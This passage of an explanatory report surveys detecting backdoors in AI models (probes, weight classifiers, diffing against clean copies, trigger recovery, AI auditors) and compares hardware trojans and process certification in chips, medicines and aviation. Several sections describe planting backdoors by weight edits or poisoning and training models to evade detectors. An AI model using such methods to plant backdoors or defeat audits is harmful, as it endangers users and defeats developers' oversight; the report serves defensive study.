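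Even a 10% catch rate would be a problem for an attacker who had to use the trigger repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, ten attempts would raise at least one about 65% of the time, and anyone who investigated it would have a prompt containing the trigger. An attacker who needed the backdoor to work only once would face a much lower risk of being caught.

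A probe also protects only the copies of a model that run with it. A company that serves a model from its own computers can put a probe on every request, but once the weights are public, each user has to set one up. When the suspect is an insider, the developer must also make sure that person can't switch off the probe or change its threshold.

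## Can the weights alone reveal tampering, and does a clean copy help?

The weights that produce a backdoor are in the model's file even while the backdoor is dormant and a probe has nothing to measure. An auditor could therefore look for the backdoor there without running the model. The seventh premise is that inspecting the weights doesn't expose all tampering, even when the auditor has a clean copy for comparison.

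Nobody can recognise a backdoor by reading billions of unlabelled numbers, so weight analysis relies on examples. Researchers collect many models that they know to be clean or tampered, and reduce each one to a list of statistics, such as the average, the spread and the extreme values of the weights in each layer. They then train a classifier to separate the two groups. One of the simplest kinds multiplies each statistic s by a learned number c, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

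P(tampered) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + b))

Reese and colleagues report that one such method had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two of the three TrojAI contest rounds on malware detectors and 0.95 in a round on language tasks. In six of seven rounds, it processed all the test models in less than an hour. But its ROC-AUC was only 0.72 in the third malware round and 0.75 in a round on models that locate objects in pictures. Methods like this also give the auditor only a probability, whereas trigger inversion can produce a trigger that anyone can try.

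### Why small models are easier

Another TrojAI team measured how much a reference model helps. Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect model's before classifying raised ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round. In another object-detection round, the method did little better than guessing with or without a reference, although another method scored 0.93.

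Subtraction works when the suspect and the reference started from the same pre-trained model, because it removes everything they still have in common. If two models were trained from different random starting points, the order of their neurons (the small computing units in each layer) is arbitrary, so the fifth neuron in one may correspond to the 90th in the other. The team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing them. This raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit-recognition networks trained from scratch. For one type of image model with a common starting point, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

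Larger models are harder to check because they have more spare capacity. A backdoor that requires a total change of 1 could change ten weights by 0.1 each or 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each, and changes as small as 0.0001 can't be told apart from ordinary differences. Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They advise some caution because the larger models also had different designs and yielded more statistics, which a classifier needs more examples to learn from.

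Much of the recent work on language models concerns adapters, small files of weight changes that users download and add to a public model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfectly separating clean from poisoned adapters for three families of models, but leaves attackers who adapt to the detector to future work. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on a wide mixture of attacks and adapters. It separated clean from poisoned adapters almost perfectly for the kinds in its training data and also did well on unfamiliar ones.

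Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that such success can depend heavily on the model. A single statistic perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The 0.65 figure is rough because Lelle had only four clean adapters for the larger model. In that model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. An alarm threshold set for adapters of one size also failed on other sizes, catching no poisoned adapters of a smaller size and flagging every clean adapter of a larger one. An auditor can see the size in the file and set a separate threshold for each.

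### Microsoft's Lazarus study

An attacker can plant a backdoor without training the model, by editing its weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to make an AI agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They say their method, Lazarus, could be used by third parties who share altered models or by insiders who can change a developer's weights before release.

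The study also tested whether auditors could detect the edits without a reference model, using 114 edited models, all variants of three originals, and 103 unedited public ones. Two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, first examined each model for up to two hours, with no hints about the attack.

| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
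| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra was very good at finding edits, and its alarms were almost always right, but it never labeled any model clean. Opus 5.5 labeled 93% of the clean models clean, but also 41% of the edited ones. By the formula for clean results, a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 reduces the odds of tampering by only a little more than half.

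The researchers then turned the clues that AI auditors had used into automatic checks, and added others based on their own knowledge of the attack. On 66 models set aside for testing, the combined detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). Used alone, the checks derived from the AI auditors' work caught just as many edited models but flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. Knowledge of the attack therefore removed most of the false alarms, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar kind of edit would lack that knowledge. The researchers tested the detector only on edits made by their own method.

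A false-positive rate of 9.7% would be a serious problem for anyone screening a large collection. If a repository held 10,000 models and 10 had been edited in this way, the detector would probably flag 9 of those 10 and about 967 of the 9,990 clean models, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. The 9.7% estimate comes from only 31 clean test models, so the actual rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%, which would mean about 200 to 2,600 false alarms.

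The repository could have GPT-6 Astra audit the 976 flagged models. At two hours each, that would take at most 1,952 hours, which many copies running in parallel could finish in a day. If the two checks erred independently, about 9 false alarms and 6 or 7 of the edited models would remain, few enough for a person to investigate easily. But the second check would also miss two or three edited models that the first had caught, and the errors may not be independent, since the detector was partly based on what AI auditors look for.

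A model that passed the first check would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of containing such an edit, down from 1 in 1,000. It could still contain any other kind of backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its original

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, drew the same distinction between detecting edits and showing that a model is safe. He said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

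The comparison starts with a subtraction:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

If the supplier claims to be passing on an exact copy, any nonzero difference proves that somebody changed it. If the supplier has openly fine-tuned the model, almost every weight will differ a little, and the auditor has to look at how the changes are distributed. Suppose honest fine-tuning changes the weights of each of 12,000 neurons by about 1%. Seven neurons whose weights had changed by 50% would stand out. The Lazarus researchers therefore recommend comparing every model with its declared base, the model its supplier claims to have made it from.

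A backdoor planted by fine-tuning doesn't stand out like this, because it changes the weights as broadly as any other fine-tuning. The auditor then has to work out what the change does, which researchers call model diffing. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) did this by splitting the difference in each layer into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the activity entering that part of the network, each u is what the fine-tuning adds to the output when the pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. The terms with the largest σ describe the main things the model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan used them to monitor a running model. Like a probe, such a monitor can flag a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it.

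In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated these directions into words instead, which an auditor can do before anyone uses the trigger. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One made the model bring up whales after a password, and another made it criticise Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him. They trained one of the five in two ways and made a second version of each model, meant to leave no trace in ordinary text, which gave 12 models. The best weight comparison ranked about 72,500 words by how strongly the weight changes pointed to them. In 11 of the 12 models, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. For the whale backdoor, a whale-related word came first.

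Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one of the 11 successes, the control's list was much the same, so the method had detected that the fine-tuning concerned refusals, not that there was a backdoor. Whales would presumably also top the list for a backdoor-free model fine-tuned for marine biologists. Someone has to judge whether a topic belongs on a model's list, which is easier for whales in a coding model than for a slight preference in a model that discusses politics.

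No single method withstood every attempt to evade it. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text also ranked a whale-related word first, but the word fell to 8,582nd place in the version meant to leave no trace, while the weight comparison still ranked it first. Two other changes, aimed at weight comparison, lowered the word to 101st and 261st place in that comparison but did not affect the output comparison. Running both comparisons should therefore catch an attacker who has prepared for only one.

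These results also come from favourable conditions. The planted examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers haven't tested smaller shares. In a large, legitimate fine-tuning run, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate training.

### Finding the trigger in the difference

A comparison can sometimes reveal the trigger as well. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the weight changes respond to each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores were nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of a model tend to respond to the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual score in a handful of clean versions:

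adjusted score = (score in the suspect − average score in clean versions) ÷ standard deviation in clean versions

For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" had the highest adjusted score out of 49,152 tokens. In two models with roughly 360 million parameters each, the method ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar tested three triggers with and without the adjustment, and the method found none of them without it. The auditor therefore needed both a clean copy and several clean fine-tuned versions of it.

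Khilar then tried to defeat the method. Some attempts failed, but training a backdoored model specifically against the statistic worked every time and left the backdoor fully effective. Khilar has not tested the adjusted score on models larger than about 500 million parameters.

The paper also mentions a recent argument by Kaneko that a backdoor planted through training examples can't rely on a secret check that is hard to learn, because the model has to learn the check during training. On this argument, someone with the weights could reconstruct any check that training can install. If Kaneko is right, data poisoners cannot plant the signature backdoor, although an insider who writes weights directly still could. The argument shows only that reconstruction is possible in principle, and the weak results on large models suggest that auditors are a long way from doing it routinely.

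### When there is no clean copy

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) treats it as unrealistic to assume that an auditor has a clean reference model. When an employee of a leading AI company checks the company's own model, for example, the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and the employee can't be sure that any copy is clean. The benchmark therefore gives the auditor the weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but no training data or reference model. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

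The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time, without analysing the weights, and ranked them by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger found only jailbreaks, which are strings that make even a clean model misbehave.

The 14 first places overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of tokens to try. In one of the models, 97% of random tokens also produced the behaviour, so the trigger's first place meant very little. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious, though that doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

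The weights helped separate triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends on its weights when it processes a given input. Planted triggers tended to reduce this dependence by at least 20%, while most jailbreaks did not. Keeping only the candidates that met this threshold removed most of the false leads and nearly none of the real triggers. Still, no method exposed every backdoor.

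Hughes and colleagues also noticed that some backdoors changed a model's score on a truthfulness test by up to 10%, and they recommend watching for such shifts. But they measured each shift against a matching clean model, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

### Where the clean copy comes from

Whether comparison can expose an insider depends largely on when the insider acted. If someone edits the final weights just before release, a copy saved an hour earlier is an excellent reference, as long as the developer is sure that the same person couldn't replace that copy too. If they did replace it, the two files would match and the comparison would miss the edit.

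If the insider poisons the original training data, every later copy contains the backdoor, and subtracting one copy from another cancels it out. A copy from before the poisoning may be clean, but almost all of the model's weights have changed since then. The difference between the two includes most of what the model has learned, perhaps including how to program, and the backdoor is a tiny part of it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, at least 200 times less than the share of planted examples that Petrowitsch and colleagues used.

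The developer could train a second model as the reference. This would cost about as much as training the first, and using the same data would probably plant the same backdoor again. Using different data would require proof that nobody had poisoned that data too. A buyer who used another company's public model as the reference would have to trust that company, and the model's weights would not correspond to the suspect model's anyway.

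An auditor who uses a reference therefore also needs the developer's records of who trained it, on what data, and who has been able to change it since. With good records, comparison is probably the most reliable way to catch late changes to a model, but it can't show that the original was clean.

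## What did chipmakers learn from the same problem?

Chipmakers have worried about hidden circuits for about two decades, and they cannot rule them out by testing finished chips. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, which usually stays inactive until a rare condition occurs. Engineers call the condition the trigger and the trojan's effect the payload, as AI researchers do with backdoors.

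Most companies that design chips pay another company's factory, called a foundry, to make them. The designer sends the foundry a file that gives the exact shape and position of every component. Someone at the foundry could make a malicious change to the circuit, called a hardware trojan, before production, and a dishonest engineer could make one earlier, during design. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, publicly raised concerns about the US military's reliance on chips made abroad, according to *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014). The paper adds that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Most of the evidence therefore comes from trojans that researchers built themselves, as it does for AI backdoors.

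### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

Foundries and their customers test chips mainly for manufacturing defects. Their software picks test inputs that exercise as many of the design's gates as possible. Gates are small circuits that each perform one logical step. A trojan added at the foundry has gates that aren't in the design, so the software doesn't pick any inputs to test them.

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) put a hardware trojan into a working processor. Earlier designs had counted rare events with hundreds of logic gates. Yang's team instead used an analogue part, a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a certain wire switches and slowly leaks it. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. A program written to switch it often can fill the capacitor and then gain full control of the processor.

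The trojan could be as small as one extra gate in a processor with about 100,000 gates. It worked on all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it. Five programs are a small sample, but the team had trouble triggering the trojan even on purpose and had to write special low-level code to do it. If a test did trigger it, the chip might still have passed, because most software runs the same way whether or not it has full control of the processor.

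### Golden chips

Testers can also measure a chip's side channels, such as its power use, heat, timing and radio emissions. They run the same inputs on the suspect chip and on a "golden" chip that they know is clean, and flag the suspect chip if the measurements differ by more than the normal variation. This can expose a trojan before anyone triggers it, because its circuit draws a little power while monitoring for the trigger.

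According to Becker and colleagues, such comparisons can typically detect a trojan only if it makes up at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the circuit, and A2 can be about ten times smaller. The processor used roughly 17 to 24 milliwatts while running the benchmark programs. Yang and colleagues' power readings varied by up to 3 microwatts in either direction, while the trigger circuit added at most 0.5 microwatts in their simulations. Averaging many readings would reduce the measurement noise, but not the natural differences between clean chips.

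The tester also has to obtain a golden chip, a problem Becker (2013) raised in a talk. The standard method is to take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design file. This destroys the chip, so the tester has to assume that others from the same batch are identical. One sample could be enough to reveal an attack that altered every chip, but if the attacker altered only one in 100, a sample of ten would have about a 10% chance of including an altered chip.

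### Comparing a chip with its design

Becker's team looked for a change that would not show even in the photographs. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. By changing the dopants in a few transistors, the team could permanently hold a gate's output at one value without changing the wiring.

They applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for purposes such as secret keys. The change reduced the number of unpredictable bits from 128 to any number the attacker chose. With 32 unpredictable bits, for example, an attacker would have to try at most about 4 billion possibilities instead of more than 10^38. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's standard randomness tests.

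Becker's team believed that the best available optical inspection could not reveal such changes. Within a year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could distinguish the dopants. This requires photographing a lower layer of the chip, which takes up to 16 times as many images. The trojan had relied on the limits of existing inspection methods and, unlike the cryptographic backdoors, came with no proof that a better method would also fail to detect it.

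*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested the comparison on chips from four manufacturing generations. Engineers name each generation by a size in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. The red team couldn't alter chips that already existed, so it made ten changes to each design file so that the chip appeared to contain added or replaced cells (standard building blocks made of a few transistors). The blue team, which didn't know where the changes were, photographed the chips and used software to compare every cell with the design file.

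| Generation | Cells compared | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* suggests that a cleaner room, a specialised microscope and machine learning would improve the results.

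These results are much better than any achieved by inspecting a language model without a reference. Each alarm also identifies a single cell, which a person can check against the design. The results cast some doubt on A2's resistance to inspection. Yang's team made their chip at 65 nm, a generation in which the blue team found every change, so software that checks each cell against the file would probably have flagged the extra gate. The team had thought that someone looking through a microscope would have little hope of noticing it among so many similar gates. Nobody appears to have tried the software check on A2 itself.

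The method is harder to apply to large modern chips. The team examined less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At the same rate, a chip of 100 square millimetres would take about five months on one microscope and produce about 37,000 false alarms. The most advanced factories now make features much smaller than those on the 28 nm chip. The red team placed its changes at random rather than designing them to escape the comparison.

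More fundamentally, Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design contains no trojan. If an engineer put one in the design file, the finished chip would match the file, and comparing the two would not reveal the trojan.

### Trusted factories

The US government responded mainly by trying to control who made its chips. According to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), the National Security Agency opened its own chip plant in 1990 and hired National Semiconductor to run it. In 2004 the Pentagon started the Trusted Foundry programme, under which IBM made advanced chips for the whole government. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) that the programme established trust by assessing the people and processes involved, including through security clearances.

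By August 2014 the Pentagon had accredited 64 suppliers, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology it needed. Two months later IBM announced that it was handing its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the US. GAO warned that the Pentagon's access to leading-edge chips had become uncertain, and criticised the Pentagon for depending on one supplier without preparing an alternative.

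It is hard to say how much the Pentagon has spent just to be able to trust its chips. A 2014 budget document from the Defense Logistics Agency lists about $27 million to $35 million a year for Trusted Foundry from 2013 to 2019, though the later figures are projections. Munoz's *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal* reports that in 2023 the Pentagon signed a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries worth $3.1 billion. That contract pays for making chips as well as for security.

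The programme also restricted which chips the military could get. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that the programme's factories were far behind the leading edge and that it had limited the Pentagon's choice of partners. A state-of-the-art factory needs enormous sales to cover its costs, but the military buys many kinds of chip in small quantities. The report concluded that neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers could maintain such factories for military use alone.

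Split manufacturing was meant to reduce the need for a trusted foundry. An untrusted foundry makes the transistors and some of the wiring, and a trusted one adds the rest, so that an attacker at the first foundry can't easily tell what each part of the circuit does. IARPA, which later ran TrojAI, funded research on this approach, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on detecting trojans.

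Yang and colleagues doubted that split manufacturing would stop a trojan like their A2. They cite research in which an attacker could work out up to 96% of the missing wires from the way layout software typically arranges chips. A2 also changes parts that the untrusted foundry would still make. Moving almost all the wiring to the trusted factory might work, but that factory would have to make extremely fine connections, and in 2016 nobody had made a chip showing this was practical.

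### From trusting people to checking records

In 2020 the Pentagon began moving towards "quantifiable assurance", which relies on data from design and manufacturing instead of on security-cleared staff and factories. Such data might show an unexplained delay during which someone could have tampered with a batch, or that the factory had treated one customer's chips differently. But the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that officials had missed a January 2021 deadline for the necessary standards, and that the National Security Agency had declined to help lead the work.

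Congress then asked the Air Force's chief scientist for an independent review. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) presents the consensus of a panel of 27 experts, which found that Trusted Foundry mainly kept secrets from leaking. It relied on good commercial practice to keep the chips free of tampering, without verifying that they were. The panel thought it was "reasonable to assume (but impossible to prove)" that cleared staff had not subverted production.

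The panel also concluded that the Pentagon had concentrated on the wrong stage. It rated the risk of tampering as high in design, packaging, testing and configuration, but fairly low in a modern factory, where it thought altering a chip unnoticed would be extremely difficult. A2 seems to contradict this, since it was meant to show that a foundry could hide a trojan. But Yang's team had prepared the layout themselves, so they knew more about the circuit than a foundry worker normally would. They expected that such a worker could reconstruct the missing information, though they acknowledged that this would be harder.

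The Potomac Institute disputes the panel's description of the programme, calling the name "Trusted Foundry" a misnomer because the programme also covers design, packaging and testing. Even so, Coleman points out that most of the Pentagon's chips are ordinary commercial products that never go through trusted suppliers.

In a pilot that checked records for three military chip designs, the companies already collected nearly all the data the government wanted, and the review exposed vulnerabilities nobody had noticed. But checking records also had problems. Suppliers were reluctant to share proprietary information, and reviewers struggled with the volume of material they received. The panel rejected the word "quantifiable" because it thought experts could evaluate assurance from evidence but not measure it. It recommended using both approaches together.

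The US still funds trusted factories. GlobalFoundries' 2023 contract was its third consecutive ten-year agreement of this kind, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. In July 2026, Intel completed a five-year programme to develop leading-edge manufacturing in the US for commercial and defence customers (Intel, 2026). It has also won up to $3 billion for a related project, Secure Enclave.

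### How far the comparison with AI holds

The eighth premise is true of tests that leave the chip intact, but it is too strong if "testing" includes taking chips apart. A chipmaker with a trustworthy design file and a good microscope can check a sample of chips quite thoroughly. An auditor of a language model has no equivalent of that file. Even with the training code and data, nobody can work out what any particular weight should be without repeating the training.

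The parts of a chip also have known functions. If the design specifies one kind of gate and the photograph shows another, something is wrong, even if no one understands what the change would do. In an AI model, a weight of 0.013 is neither right nor wrong by itself, even if it differs from the same weight in a clean copy.

In other respects models are much easier to inspect. An auditor can read every weight exactly and give identical copies to other auditors without damaging the original. A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single weight. Customers can then confirm that they received the same file that the auditors examined. Chip buyers have no such check, because a clean result for one chip doesn't prove that the next is clean. Hashes are therefore a fairly simple remedy for AI's equivalent of the malicious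 foundry, the chip threat that has worried governments most, as long as the developer's original file is sound.

An insider who poisons training data is more like an engineer who puts a trojan in a chip's design. The auditor has no clean copy of the model to compare against, just as chipmakers have no golden chip when the design itself is compromised. But chipmakers can still read the design, and their test software can target every gate in it, including the trojan's. A model's training data and code are also readable, but its finished weights are not, and one neuron may contribute to thousands of unrelated behaviours.

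Side-channel measurement is of little use for finding backdoors in models. A hardware trojan needs extra or altered parts, but a backdoor can be stored in weights that the model would have had anyway. Two models of the same design normally do the same number of calculations per token, so a dormant backdoor need not use extra power. Someone attacking a model also avoids a trade-off that chip attackers face. Yang and colleagues note that dopant changes are hard to see but hard to combine with a complicated trigger, while a trojan with its own trigger circuit adds circuitry that an inspector might find.

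Chipmakers' preferred defence is to have trusted circuits monitor the untrusted ones while the chip is running, because the attacker eventually has to use the trojan. An activation probe applies the same principle to a deployed AI model.

Trusted Foundry is also a warning to anyone who wants to secure training instead of inspecting models. The Pentagon spent years vetting the people in its factories, while the panel thought the greater risks were in design and testing. A developer could make the same mistake by guarding its finished weights closely while letting many people change the training data without review. Security rules also left the military with outdated chips, and an AI developer under similar rules would be tempted to drop the rules once a competitor got ahead.

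## When do other industries certify the process instead of the product?

The Pentagon followed a decades-old practice from other industries when it accredited chip factories under its Trusted Foundry programme. Regulators can use two kinds of evidence. Product evidence comes from examining the finished product, for example by opening a vial, running a program or reading a model's weights. Process evidence concerns how people made it, including the materials and tools they used, what they measured and who checked the work. Inspecting a finished AI model yields only product evidence.

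Regulators generally turn to evidence about how a product was made when no practical test of the product itself could give them enough confidence. The ninth premise, that other industries do this, is easy to confirm. How useful the evidence is is harder to judge, because it varies greatly between medicines, aircraft software and security products.

### Sterile medicines

A laboratory has to open a vial to test whether it is sterile, so a manufacturer can test only a sample of each batch. FDA's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing*, guidance that the US medicines regulator issued in 2004, gives an example. Suppose 0.1% of the vials in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated, and the laboratory tests 20. Each vial has a 99.9% chance of being sterile, so the chance that all 20 pass is

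0.999^20 ≈ 0.98

If ten vials were contaminated, the batch would still pass 98% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the laboratory would have to open about 2,600 vials, more than a quarter of the batch. If 20 vials pass, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the contamination rate is below about 14%.

A manufacturer that heats the sealed vials can justify much more confidence than this, because heat kills bacteria at a predictable rate. If a vial starts with N heat-resistant spores, and D is the time that it takes to kill 90% of them, then after a time t

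expected survivors = N × 10^(−t/D)

If a vial starts with a million spores and D, the time needed to kill 90% of them, is one minute, about one spore survives after six minutes. After 12 minutes, about one vial in a million would still contain a live spore. The FDA asks manufacturers to show that a sterilisation process achieves this level or better. By the rule of three, they would have to test three million vials and find no live spores to show the same thing by testing the product.

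The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct, so manufacturers have to validate the process. They load the steriliser as they would for a real batch, put temperature sensors and resistant spores in the places hardest to heat, and check that the spores die. Each batch's records must then show that the steriliser repeated the validated cycle. EU rules on veterinary medicines, published on EUR-Lex in 2025, describe such measurements as more accurate and relevant than a test of the end product.

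Some medicines can't be sterilised in their final containers. Their manufacturers sterilise the drug, the vials and the stoppers separately and put them together in a very clean room. No formula predicts how often a worker will contaminate a vial, so the evidence is weaker. Manufacturers rehearse the process by filling vials with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug and checking whether anything grows. In a rehearsal with more than 10,000 vials, FDA expects an investigation if one is contaminated and a new validation if two are. But even 10,000 clean vials would only show that the contamination rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the limit for heat. FDA therefore recommends this method only when heating or irradiating the sealed product isn't feasible, and expects manufacturers to also monitor the air, the surfaces and the staff.

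All of these regulators have kept the final test. US rules require one for every batch sold as sterile. Health Canada's *Annex 1 to the Good manufacturing practices guide* treats it as the last in a series of controls, and adds that a pass cannot make up for faulty production. The European Commission's *Manufacture of Sterile Medicinal Products* (2008) likewise forbids manufacturers to rely solely on any test of the finished product. As in a search for backdoors, a failed test is much stronger evidence than a pass. One contaminated vial is enough to fail the whole batch, unless the company can prove that the laboratory caused the contamination.

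### Aircraft software

As Butler and Finelli calculated, nobody can test flight software for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how the developer wrote and checked the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US industry body RTCA published in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to satisfy US rules on aircraft software. The standard lists objectives, activities that can achieve them, and the evidence a developer needs to produce for each objective.

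Safety engineers assign each piece of aircraft software to one of five levels based on how much harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect the aircraft's operation. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, the level determines how rigorous development and testing must be. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

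The standard also requires traceability in both directions, which Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* dates to the previous version, DO-178B. A reviewer should be able to start from any requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to start from any piece of code and find the requirement that justifies including it in the aircraft.

For Level A software, developers must also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. They have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but as few as 11 well-chosen tests can show this.

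The rule is meant to expose gaps in testing, but it could also expose a crude backdoor in ordinary code. Suppose a program unlocks a door if the user enters the right password *or* types a secret phrase. To satisfy the rule, the developer would need a test in which the secret phrase alone opened the door. No requirement mentions the phrase, so tests based on the requirements would never enter it, and the coverage report would show a gap. An AI model's weights contain no separate conditions that a tester could check in this way.

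The FAA can ask to see any of the evidence. It also gives some credit for a good record. A developer can keep using its older DO-178B procedures for new software if those procedures have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same or a higher level.

Aviation software has been very safe, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the standard. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that many people credit certification for the industry's record. It also cites a comparison of software certified to Levels A and B of DO-178B, which found no discernible difference in the remaining anomalies, many of which were serious. The main extra requirement at Level A is the testing of individual conditions, and in a survey the study cites, 59% of respondents said this testing rarely revealed errors and another 12% said it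 never did.

### Security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. An evaluation covers a product's security functions and the measures meant to give customers confidence in them (Persson, 2024, *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*). Developers can choose among seven levels of assurance. The higher levels require more detailed design documents, more testing and tighter control over the development environment. The top three also require formal specifications, which state in mathematical language what the product should do.

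An evaluation therefore uses evidence about both the product and the process. Evaluators review test results and may try to break into the product. They also check how it was made, using iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 15408-3*, which lists requirements for secure development, delivery and configuration management (tracking exactly which version of each file went into the product). They can visit the development site to check who can enter it, who can change the code and how the company protects finished copies on their way to customers. These checks are closer to what a buyer worried about backdoors would want than anything in the rules for medicines, because they partly address deliberate tampering.

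The certificates have been a poor guide to security. The National Research Council describes Microsoft's evaluation of Windows 2000 at level 4, the highest that most commercial products attempt. The process cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. Once in use, Windows Server 2003 had about half as many critical vulnerabilities as Windows 2000, although it had not yet been evaluated. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors. The evaluation did not examine code closely enough to find such errors.

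Part of the problem was that evaluators concentrated on security features, such as the controls on who can open a file, while attackers look for a weakness anywhere in the product. The council compares this to judging a building's security by checking its door locks. Vendors could often exclude troublesome features from the version evaluators examined. They also typically hired a contractor to write the necessary documents, so a product could pass without evaluators understanding very well how it worked.

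This comparison involves only two products from one company, and it is about 20 years old. Evaluators now work from a newer rulebook, the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The comparison also counted accidental flaws, so it provides little evidence about whether site checks deter people from planting backdoors. Microsoft reduced the flaws by changing its own process, so the comparison isn't an argument against process controls in general. Its developers had begun to analyse likely attacks during design and run automated checks on the code. Those steps found errors, whereas much of the formal evaluation consisted of checking documents.

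### A compiler that reproduced its own backdoor

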